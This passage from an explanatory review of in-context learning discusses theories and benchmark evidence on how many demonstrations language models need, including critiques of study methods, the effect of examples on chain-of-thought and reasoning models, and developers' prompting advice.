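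η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

This is a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new input. Attention layers compute weighted sums of this type.

On this account, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how much of the function is unknown. A linear function with eight unknown weights takes eight noise-free demonstrations to determine. A model that had memorised a thousand particular functions could usually identify the right one from a single exact demonstration, but it would fail on any function outside its list.

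Raventós and colleagues studied when a network learns to make the best predictions for the particular tasks in its training data, and when it learns to do so for the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Azizian and Hasan explain this distinction in Bayesian terms. The first behaviour resembles task recognition and the second resembles task learning. For linear functions with 16 or 64 examples in the context, the second behaviour required training on thousands of different tasks, though other work found that this number varies widely with the set-up.

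The two accounts can therefore agree. If the weights and the noise both follow normal distributions, the best Bayesian prediction is exactly the one that ridge regression, a standard fitting method, produces. In practice, the accounts differ over whether a model's prior covers a short list of tasks or a broad family.

Rød and colleagues found that demonstrations of one function can interfere with learning the next. They trained small transformers on linear functions of two numbers and on quadratic ones, which use the squares of the numbers, but never mixed the two in one training sequence. At test time, they put up to 20 linear examples in the prompt, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for a quadratic prediction. Without linear examples, the error was almost always zero after more than two quadratic examples, which is consistent with the function having two unknown weights. Each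 added linear example raised the error, and later quadratic examples reduced it by less and less.

The networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest, while those trained on both in random order recovered least. The fast recovery was partly due to forgetting, since the same networks did worse when the test ended with a linear function.

The odds formula predicts this interference because linear examples count as evidence for a linear function, which the quadratic examples then have to outweigh. A learner trained on prompts where the task changes partway through could discard the earlier examples, but these networks were not trained on such prompts. The networks are tiny, so the experiment does not show how strongly unrelated demonstrations would affect a large language model.

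### Shorter rules, fewer examples

Models can also learn a rule that was never in their training text, which choosing among the concepts of that text cannot explain. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, propose that models combine familiar operations into new rules. They assume a grammar generates text by assembling reusable parts, such as "the capital of" or "repeat this for every item in a list". A rule's description length D is the number of parts needed to build it. Each added part lowers the rule's prior probability by at most a fixed factor, so log(1 / prior) grows at most in proportion to D, and by the odds formula so does k. If every extra part made a rule ten times less probable and each demonstration favoured it by 10 to 1, each extra part would require one more demonstration.

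Their main theorem bounds the total number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes when tested once with each number of demonstrations from 0 to n − 1. The total is at most proportional to Rₙ + D, where Rₙ measures how much harder the grammar makes it to repeat an operation n times than to do it once. The bound holds because each mistake gives the predictor information about the rule, and a short rule contains little information. If the bound were six, the predictor would make at most six mistakes on average across the 60 tests with 0 to 59 demonstrations. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it can be used to rank rules by difficulty but doesn't give a numerical bound for any of them.

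A second theorem concerns chain-of-thought demonstrations. If a task consists of two operations, a predictor given only final answers has to identify the combination, which has a longer description than either operation alone. When the demonstrations show the intermediate result, the predictor can identify each operation separately.

Hahn and Goyal tested these ideas on transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters, trained on text from a simple grammar of this kind. Tasks with longer definitions generally needed more demonstrations. Some tasks applied two operations in turn that the training documents had never combined. On these, even the largest network failed when the demonstrations gave only answers, but the smallest succeeded when they also showed the intermediate step. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, also learned simple string manipulations from fewer demonstrations when the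 manipulations had shorter definitions.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of nouns. Each noun was a neighbour of the one before it in a hidden network, either a ring with 16 links or a grid with 24. The model's learning curves implied lower starting odds for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, compared with 64 for the ring. This fits a preference for short descriptions, but a comparison of only two networks is limited evidence, and the grid also allows more possible next words at many steps.

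A preference for short rules does not always help. "Multiply the first two numbers and add the third" may well be shorter than the deep rule for the baker's problem. If so, the model would favour it from the start, and demonstrations in the usual order would never correct that.

### Where real models break the assumptions

The odds formula gives every demonstration full weight as evidence, but in real models each one adds less than the last. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits learning curves by letting the evidence grow with k^(1−α) instead of k, where α lies between 0 and 1. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same form for sequence length. With α = 0.5, the three and five demonstrations required in the worked example become 9 and 25.

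A product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order, so the order of the demonstrations should not matter. It does matter in real models, and even in the GINC networks, where Xie and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 10 to 40% across all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites further evidence against strict Bayesian inference from a test in which language models violated the martingale property. Under this property, a learner's predictions should not drift, on average, when it adds examples drawn from its own predictions.

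Xie and colleagues also assume that the right concept was present in training. When they tested GINC networks on five new concepts, demonstrations did not help. GPT-3, by contrast, learned the invented pairing of sports with animals. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that models might build such rules from general operations like swapping and copying, which is similar to Hahn and Goyal's proposal. Azizian and Hasan show that if the prior gives the true task zero weight, the error may not disappear no matter how many demonstrations there are.

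In their experiments, transformers trained on a wider spread of linear tasks, with more extreme ones, did better on test tasks far from the typical ones. They did slightly worse on typical tasks, and the advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks. A theory of how many demonstrations a real model needs would therefore have to account for its training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most large models.

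Finally, a model that recognises the baker's rule with certainty but multiplies wrongly half the time will score about 50%, and more demonstrations of the rule will not help. In the scaling law, this is a low P⁺, which does not depend on the priors or the odds.

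## Benchmark results with one to 32 examples

Researchers cannot yet work out from theory how many demonstrations a real model needs, so they have to test. Brown and colleagues did this on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020. Later models have long surpassed GPT-3's scores, but its results show how unevenly demonstrations help.

GPT-3's context window held at most 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. When a task had separate development questions, Brown and colleagues tried a few different numbers of demonstrations on those and used the best one for the test. More demonstrations usually worked better, but not always. The number chosen ranged from 5 for a reading test based on dialogues to 100 for puzzles about single words. For most tasks, they drew a new random set of demonstrations for every test question, so each score averages over many sets.

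| Task (GPT-3, % correct) | No demonstrations | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 (k = 20) |
| Winograd: which noun a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 (k = 7) |
| ARC Challenge: school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 (k = 50) |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 (k = 50) |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 (k = 100) |
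| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 (k = 100) |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 (k = 100) |

The SAT analogies come from an American college entrance exam and ask which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. College applicants averaged 57%, which GPT-3 exceeded with a single demonstration. The test had 374 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about five points. The rise of 11.5 points from zero to 20 demonstrations is therefore clearer than the rise from zero to one or from one to 20. On Winograd and ARC, demonstrations made almost no difference.

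The gains were far larger on puzzles that Brown and colleagues made up, such as turning "b.r!e/a d" back into "bread". They take this as a sign that GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt, because it could hardly solve them without examples and they probably did not appear in its training data, though the researchers could not confirm their absence. Reversing a word is as simple a rule as removing symbols, yet GPT-3 scored below 1% on it even with 100 demonstrations. This suggests a limit to what demonstrations can teach. The model reads tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it has trouble working with single letters, and demonstrations cannot give it that ability.

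One demonstration can also be worse than none. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a model given only the passage cannot know that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues wrote the demonstrations as sentences with a blank to fill. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They suggest that the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

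### One random example against eight

*How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the later demonstrations add to the first. The study tested code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, on eight sets of questions, mostly arithmetic. Researchers usually prompted for these tasks with seven or eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues had written by hand for their study introducing chain-of-thought prompting. Chen and colleagues compared the full set with one demonstration picked from it at random.

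Using one demonstration instead of the full set lowered accuracy by 0 to 7 points. GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths word problems, was at the upper end of that range, with about 52% accuracy for one demonstration and about 60% for all eight, so the other seven added roughly one point each. Schoch and Ji's averaged curves also rose early, over the first eight examples, and then flattened. The single-demonstration comparison does not include a prompt with no demonstrations, so it does not show how much the first one adds.

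To explain the result, Chen and colleagues tested every question with each of the eight demonstrations alone. They call a demonstration positive for a question if the model answers correctly with it, and negative otherwise. A question is easy if at least six demonstrations are positive, and hard if at most one is. On MultiArith, another arithmetic set, 94% of questions were easy and none were hard, so extra demonstrations could improve almost nothing. On GSM8K, 40% were easy and 28% hard.

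Chen and colleagues found that for 83% of GSM8K questions, at least one demonstration was enough on its own for the model to answer correctly. Prompting each question with only one such demonstration would therefore score about 83%, while the prompt with all eight, including that one, scored about 60%. They conclude that the model is bad at telling useful demonstrations from misleading ones, and that demonstrations interfere with each other.

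### How much of the gap is luck

The definition of "positive" undermines that conclusion. A demonstration is labeled positive only after the model has answered correctly, so the 83% is the best result of eight attempts, while the 60% comes from one attempt. Choosing the demonstration also requires knowing the answer, so nobody could use such a prompt in practice.

Taking the best of eight attempts can raise accuracy a lot even if all demonstrations are equally good. If every run independently succeeded 60% of the time, all eight would fail on 0.4⁸ = 0.07% of questions, so 99.9% would have a positive demonstration. Best-of-eight would then beat the full prompt's 60% by 40 points.

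The real figure was 83%, so real runs are not independent. Whichever demonstration the prompt contains, some questions are too hard for the language model and others are easy. A slightly better model of chance gives each question its own probability of success, which doesn't depend on the demonstration. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.57 and 0.53, their average is 52% and many lie near 0 or 1. The last column shows the counts on GSM8K.

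| Share of questions with | Same 52% chance for all | Chance varies by question | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no positive demonstration | 0.3% | 17% | 17% |
| at most one | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| six or more | 17% | 40% | 40% |

The middle column assumes that the choice of demonstration never matters, and it reproduces the observed counts almost exactly. The 23-point gap is therefore no evidence that the language model overlooked useful demonstrations. The choice could still matter in reality, because questions that each suited particular demonstrations could produce the same totals. The totals show only how many demonstrations worked, not whether the same ones would work again.

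Luck can affect the result even when the model's output is not random. An accident of wording in a demonstration can tip a borderline question one way, and the model may then give the same answer every time it sees that prompt, so repeating the run would not reveal the luck. A fair test would be to choose the best demonstration using one version of a question and score it on a second version with different numbers. Alternatively, the full prompt could also get eight attempts, each with its demonstrations in a different order.

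Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on easy questions with more positive demonstrations and rose on hard questions with more negative ones. They attribute both changes to interactions between demonstrations, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A prompt with one positive demonstration scores 100% by definition (the measured score was nearly 99% on GSM8K's easy questions), and a prompt with one negative demonstration scores 0%. Adding a second demonstration creates a new prompt that was not selected for its result, so accuracy can only fall from 100% or rise from 0%.

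In the model with varying chances, easy questions have an average success probability of 86% and hard ones 10%. Even without interference, accuracy should therefore fall by about 13 points on the easy questions and rise by about 10 on the hard ones. If regression is the only cause, this change happens once, at the second demonstration, and accuracy then stays level. A continued fall from two positive demonstrations to six would need another cause, and interference is a plausible one.

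None of this affects the comparison between one random demonstration and eight, since chance picked the single demonstration before the model answered.

### Curves from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use newer models, which have training in following instructions. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave five small open models between 0 and 15 answer-only demonstrations on three datasets, with ten random sets of demonstrations for each setting. Their scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and here weight every label equally. On MNLI, where the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, the best settings were these:

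| Model | F1 with none | Best F1 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 | 0.454 | one entailment example |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.686 | one entailment example |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 | 0.718 | 10 examples |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 | 0.809 | 15 examples |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.508 | 0.806 | 15 examples |

Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few examples covering the labels did as well as larger sets. Their full results are more mixed. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, ten or 15 examples gave the best score in seven, a single example in four, and two to eight examples in the other four. In many combinations, though, the score barely changed with the number of examples, so a small set often came close to the best. Each best score is also the highest of eight settings, so these scores slightly overstate how much the examples help.

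Phi-4-mini is an exception to the advice to use few examples. On MNLI, its answers collapsed to one label when it saw a single example, and its score stayed low with up to five, so a test that stopped there would have shown only harm from adding examples. With eight, its score varied widely from one set of examples to another, and with more it caught up with Gemma.

When the prompt held one example, results depended on its label. An entailment example gave the best one-shot result in 11 of the 15 combinations, although many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance and Mistral showed no reliable effect. The example probably affected results by changing the model's bias towards certain labels, since one example can hardly teach a model what entailment is. Dikaios and colleagues measured this bias as the share of a model's answers that would have to change for the labels to appear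 in their true proportions. For Llama 3.1 on MNLI, it was 14% with no example, 0.7% after one entailment example and 30% after one neutral example. For Llama 3.2, a neutral example raised it from 26% to 61%, close to the 67% of a model that always gives the same answer.

*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a much harder kind of reasoning. A program invents people, properties and rules, for instance that if one person has a certain relation to another, the second person gets a value of three times some property minus nine. The model has to chain several rules and do the arithmetic, and it cannot recall the answers from training because the facts are invented. There are four difficulty levels with 500 problems each, and all prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table below gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the four levels.

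| Model | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.5 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 48.4 |
| Phi-4 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.8 |

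Liu and colleagues found no consistent trend as they added demonstrations. Five of the six models did worse with one demonstration than with none, and three never got back to their zero-shot score. They also compared zero with three demonstrations for 29 models. With three, the average score rose for 14 models and fell for 15. No model gained more than 2.3 points, while Qwen2.5-14B lost almost 20 and Phi-4-mini-instruct lost 17. The two strongest models, GPT5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, stayed within a point of their zero-shot scores of about 96%, which left little room to improve.

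The set-up may explain part of this. The zero-shot prompt already contained detailed instructions and a sample of the required summary, so demonstrations could add little about format. Each demonstration also added its own long list of invented facts and rules, which the model had to keep separate from those of the new problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that examples can divert a model's attention in this way.

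### Why the best number varies

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, studied this variation directly, mostly with models from the GPT-3 period. They count demonstrations per class, so a count of four on a task with two classes means eight in all. GPT-3 did best with two per class on a set of customer reviews, eight on film reviews with five grades of opinion, and 32 on MPQA, a test of opinions in text. The effect of adding demonstrations also differed between models. On the film reviews, as demonstrations increased from one to eight per class, accuracy fell steadily for OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, and rose steadily for GPT-3.

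Zhao and colleagues speculate that each added demonstration gives the model more information about the task but also makes the prompt longer and less like the text the model saw in training. On this account, the best k is the point where the second effect starts to outweigh the first. On MPQA, the open model Cerebras-GPT 6.7B scored 71.5% with eight demonstrations per class, 83.1% with 16 and 79.8% with 32. The explanation is plausible and resembles Xie and colleagues' account of how the joins between demonstrations add noise, but Zhao and colleagues did not vary the two effects separately.

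Tasks differ in how much a model needs to learn from the examples. A model that already knows what a pronoun question asks for gains little from seeing seven of them, but it may need several examples to learn a fill-in-the-blank layout or an unusual set of labels. Models also differ in their prior knowledge, their label biases and how well they handle long prompts. Input length can limit the number of examples too. GPT-3's window fits at most five 400-token examples, so the best k on a task with long passages might only be the largest k that Brown and colleagues could test. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, which removes that limit for ordinary tasks.

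Some of the variation is noise. When accuracy barely changes with k, tiny differences decide which k scores highest. In the *LogiNumSynth* table, Qwen3-8B scores best at k = 3, but it beats k = 0 by only three answers out of 2,000. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also peaks at k = 3, by two answers. These margins are too small to justify putting three demonstrations in a prompt.

Even so, choosing k separately for each model and dataset can improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had each model answer a small number of specially selected training examples with different values of k, then used the value that worked best. This raised accuracy by 4.6% on average across ten models and ten datasets, compared with a fixed setting, usually four examples per class. The increase is relative, so a score of 70% would rise to about 73%.

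### What averages hide

A change in benchmark accuracy is a net result. If adding demonstrations raises accuracy from 52% to 60%, the model may have corrected 8% of its answers without introducing new errors, or corrected 30% and introduced errors in another 22%. The first case would suggest that the examples supplied something the model lacked, and the second that they mostly changed which questions it answered correctly.

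Qwen3-8B's overall score on the invented rules barely changed, from 48.6% with no demonstrations to 48.4% with five, because gains on some problems offset losses on others. Its score rose from 60.8% to 81.6% on problems with short chains of rules and large numbers, but fell from 31.4% to 12.8% on problems with long chains and small numbers.

GPT-3's average score on the development questions of SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, rose from 58.2% with no demonstrations to 68.9% with one and 73.2% with 32. But the average again obscures a failure on one test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on it with 32 demonstrations, no better than guessing.

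A smooth rise also doesn't show whether the model learned a rule from the examples or recognised a familiar task. Liu and colleagues' second measure, the share of the correct reasoning steps that a model writes down, provides slightly more evidence. With five demonstrations, Qwen3-8B's score on this measure rose from 26.7% to 37.8%, while its share of correct final answers stayed the same. The demonstrations may have improved its reasoning, or they may have taught it to write its steps in a form that the marking program could read.

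## Worked examples and models that already reason step by step

Chain-of-thought demonstrations became standard in 2022, after Wei and colleagues reported large gains on reasoning tasks from prompts with about eight of them. The same year, Kojima and colleagues showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could get a model to write out its reasoning without any examples. Developers later trained models to produce long reasoning on their own, so it is unclear what worked examples can still add.

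### A scoring error that favoured examples

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this question in open models from 2024, mainly the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and to mark its final answer with the typesetting command for a box.

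Widely used scoring programs for GSM8K ignored the box and took the last number in the response as the answer. This works for a solution that ends "The answer is 27", as the demonstrations do. But if a model answered the tulip problem with a boxed 68 and then added that 5 of the bulbs were spare, the program would record 5 and mark the answer wrong. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others in their comparison. The comparison was uneven, though, because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores.

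They also tested which part of the examples had helped under the old scoring. Replacing the questions with "xxx" lowered accuracy a little, and replacing the working as well lowered it further, though keeping the phrase "So the answer is" preserved some of the benefit. With everything replaced, accuracy fell to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The examples had mostly taught the models to end their answers in a form the scoring program could read.

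Cheng and colleagues then applied the corrected scoring to every prompt. They chose eight examples from the training data by seven methods, including random choice, similarity to the new question and number of reasoning steps. For nearly all the stronger models, prompts with examples did about as well as the zero-shot prompt or worse. With four or six examples, choosing the ones with the most steps sometimes beat zero-shot on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions out of 1,319. On MATH, almost every prompt with examples scored lower than the zero-shot prompt.

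Under the corrected scoring, the older or weaker models Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B still did clearly better with examples, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples supply reasoning steps that a weak model struggles to produce alone. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues found that a 2022 model did better with eight examples than with one. The correction may not remove every effect of format, though, because a weak model can also fail to put its answer in the box.

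### Stronger examples and garbled ones

The usual examples may be too easy for strong models, so Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Both kinds generally worked better than the usual examples. They also beat zero-shot prompting in a few settings, such as when Qwen2.5-72B received six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

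Cheng and colleagues next corrupted the examples. In one version, they replaced half of the tokens with "XXX". In others, they shuffled all the words or replaced every one. Accuracy hardly changed in most settings, and Qwen2.5-72B did as well or slightly better with half the tokens replaced. They infer that strong models ignore the examples and work from the instructions. Attention maps also showed that the model gave the examples little weight.

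The noise test is weaker evidence than it looks because intact examples had not helped these models, so garbling them had no benefit to remove. Running the same test on Llama 2 7B, which did benefit, would show whether the benefit came from the examples' content.

Another of their results also conflicts with the idea that models ignore examples. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The examples therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct ones wrong, which left the score almost unchanged but changed whether the model was right on 14% of the test. Many of these may be borderline questions, where any change in the prompt would change whether the model gets them right.

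### Reasoning models do worse with examples

A reasoning model is trained to write a long reasoning trace, with checks and changes of direction, before it answers. DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning model, R1, without examples because of concern that the usual ones lower its scores. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better examples would remove the problem. For each test question, they picked the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved problems with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1.

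All five models tested, three from the Qwen3 family and two trained on R1's traces, did worse with examples on both tests, and worse still as the number of examples rose. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, or about two to five problems, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

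Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that similar wording leads a model to treat the new problem as the one in the example and copy its steps. In their illustration, the example makes two four-digit numbers as close to each other as possible by splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem also uses the digits 1 to 8, but asks for numbers divisible by 22. The model's solution stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

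This illustration does not fully support the diagnosis, because the copied claim is true. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits total 36, so the difference must also be even, which means it is either 0 or at least 22. It cannot exceed 16, the gap between 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, so both sums are 18. The model may have reached the claim through bad reasoning, or gone wrong later by failing to require an even last digit.

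The second explanation is that models fail to extract a useful method from the example and adapt it. Here the example lists the pairs of neighbouring seats that two people may not both take. The new problem has a row of 16 chairs and forbids only choosing a chair along with both of its neighbours, so two chosen chairs in a row are allowed but three are not. The model should have listed neighbours in the same way and worked out the new restriction, but it banned all adjacent pairs. In Gentner's terms, it carried over a detail of the old problem but not the relation that mattered.

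To limit copying, Wang and colleagues had a model write its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model wrote its answer. This worked better than ordinary one-shot prompting but worse than giving no example, which suggests that the example also harms the reasoning.

Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the example out of the solving stage altogether:

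1. The model compares the two questions and notes how they differ.
2. It reads the example's solution and, guided by the comparison, writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from those notes, without the example.

An extended version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests, reviews and makes corrections. Both versions use more computation than answering once, so Wang and colleagues also compared them with majority voting, in which the model answers the question several times without examples and the most frequent answer is chosen. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs.

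| Model | One answer, no examples | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

I2S beats a single answer by 4 to 6 points, but it beats a vote among three answers by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, or two to four correct answers out of 150. On GPQA, its lead over the vote is 0.2 points or less. I2S+ falls slightly behind a vote among 32 answers on AIME and beats it for two of the three models on GPQA. Much of the improvement therefore comes from extra computation, which needs no examples. Still, the results show that a reasoning model can see an example without losing accuracy if it solves the problem from notes.

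### Long examples and the wrong question

Wang and colleagues always used similar examples with long reasoning traces, so their results do not separate the harm of similarity from the harm of length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked at length directly in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026). They mainly studied methods in which a model writes its own instructions from past attempts, but for comparison they also gave each of three models three randomly chosen examples of its own successful solutions. The table shows scores without examples, then with three.

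| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the name between two others in a list | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Following detailed constraints (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Combining facts from several texts (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
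| Operating simulated apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

Examples raised the score in seven of the 15 cases and lowered it in eight. Gemma's ten-point gain in mathematics may also be an effect of how answers were scored. Gemma often failed to box its answers. When Zhang and colleagues used a second model to extract answers from the responses marked wrong, Gemma's score without examples rose from 67.7% to about 91%.

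Ministral's loss in mathematics was the largest. To investigate this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the random examples with ones similar to each question, taken from problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The solutions to these harder problems were much longer. They then cut the number of examples from three to one, to make the prompt as long as it had been with three random ones.

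| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Responses matching an example's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One similar, with a long solution | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three similar, with long solutions | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Two prompts of equal length gave almost equal accuracy, although one had three times as many examples. This is good evidence that length matters more than the number of examples, but the test doesn't isolate length, because shortening the prompt also meant removing two examples. Matching the length raised accuracy only to the score for random examples, which was still 19 points below the score without examples.

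The last column shows that Ministral often answered a question from the examples instead of the new one. If all those responses were wrong for the new question, accuracy on the remaining responses was about 80% with the two shorter prompts and 74% with the longest. Most of the drop from 68% to 26.5% would then come from answering the wrong question, and only a small part from worse reasoning.

A second test held the quality of the example fixed. Zhang and colleagues wrote a variant of each mathematics question with the same solution method but a different final answer, and used its solution as the example. Accuracy was well above that of both the zero-shot prompt and a prompt with unrelated examples. They then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the good example or by adding unrelated ones. In both cases, accuracy improved at first but eventually fell below the zero-shot score. Repeating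 an example adds no misleading content, so the length of a prompt alone can lower accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' good example helped even though it was very similar to the new problem, whereas Wang and colleagues' similar examples did harm. This may be because Wang and colleagues' examples resembled the new problems in wording and subject, while Zhang and colleagues built theirs to share a solution method. A model can solve a problem by copying the steps of an example that uses the same method, so the gain does not show that the model understood the method in general.

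Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing examples with short lessons that the model had drawn from its own attempts, an approach similar to I2S. With three random lessons, Ministral scored 87.4% in mathematics, almost the same as with neither lessons nor examples. Where examples had helped, replacing them with lessons removed the benefit. On the task of finding a name in a list, Qwen3-8B scored 46.1% with examples, 32.0% with lessons and 31.3% with neither.

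### Examples for judgements and habits

Unlike the answers to mathematics problems, reading levels depend on the labelling scheme. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (September 2026), Thieffry and Martinc asked five open models to sort texts into levels such as school grades, giving them zero to three examples of each level. The texts came from three English collections and one of Slovenian textbooks. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the texts in the same order of difficulty as the human labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

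On average, the first example per level raised this correlation from 0.603 to 0.646, and further examples lowered it slightly. The gain from the first example was 0.080 for models that answered directly and 0.016 for models with built-in reasoning. Models without built-in reasoning still gained 0.063 when prompted to explain themselves before answering.

Thieffry and Martinc take this as a sign that examples partly substitute for reasoning. The substitution is mostly limited to ranking. The first example improved rank correlation five times as much for direct answers as for answers with built-in reasoning, compared with only about 1.3 times as much on measures of whether the model chose the right level. A reasoning model can work out that one text is harder than another, but it still has to learn where the boundary between two grades lies in a particular collection.

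The trend with k also differed between collections. As k rose from zero to three examples per level, rank correlation fell steadily from 0.797 to 0.751 on Newsela, which has the longest texts, but rose steadily from 0.553 to 0.642 on WeeBit, which has the shortest. For a quarter of the Newsela texts, at least one prompt was so long that part of the text to be rated was cut off, which never happened on WeeBit. The fall on Newsela may therefore reflect missing text as well as distraction.

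Small differences in this study are unreliable. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best configuration twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and limits on prompt length, its rank correlation changed by 0.122. Without examples, the same model's correlation changed by 0.049. Averages over several models and collections should be more stable, but an effect of 0.016 is hard to distinguish from zero.

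Examples may also change how a model reasons without changing its score. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model reasons by representing its reasoning trace as a tree of partial solutions. It records the order in which the model visits them and whether each move is a calculation, a check or a return to try another route. In one task, the model must make 24 from four numbers, such as 3, 11, 11 and 12. A model that goes straight to (3 − 11/11) × 12 gets the same score as one that first abandons several attempts, but their trees differ. Another language model draws the trees, and human judges accepted at least 80% of them on mathematics problems.

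Zeng and colleagues found that more reasoning examples did not always make a model better at breaking a problem into parts, but could lead it to check its work and backtrack more often. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that strong models did not pick up habits such as self-reflection from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The results are compatible if models imitate the visible habits of a reasoning trace without solving more problems, since checking a step helps only if the model can recognise a mistake.

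### What developers advise

The three largest American developers give different default advice. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers o3, o4-mini and other 2025 models, recommends starting with no examples and adding a few only if the requirements for the output are complex. The examples should closely match the instructions. The guide also advises against telling a reasoning model to think step by step. A general OpenAI help page recommends the same order, with "a couple of examples" as the second step and fine-tuning as the third.

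Anthropic is more favourable to examples. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, describes a few well-chosen examples as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. It also recommends examples for models that reason before answering, and suggests giving each one as a problem, a method and an expected answer. An older Anthropic page recommends three to five examples and adds that more are better, especially for complex tasks. However, Anthropic says in a blog post that examples are not always necessary.

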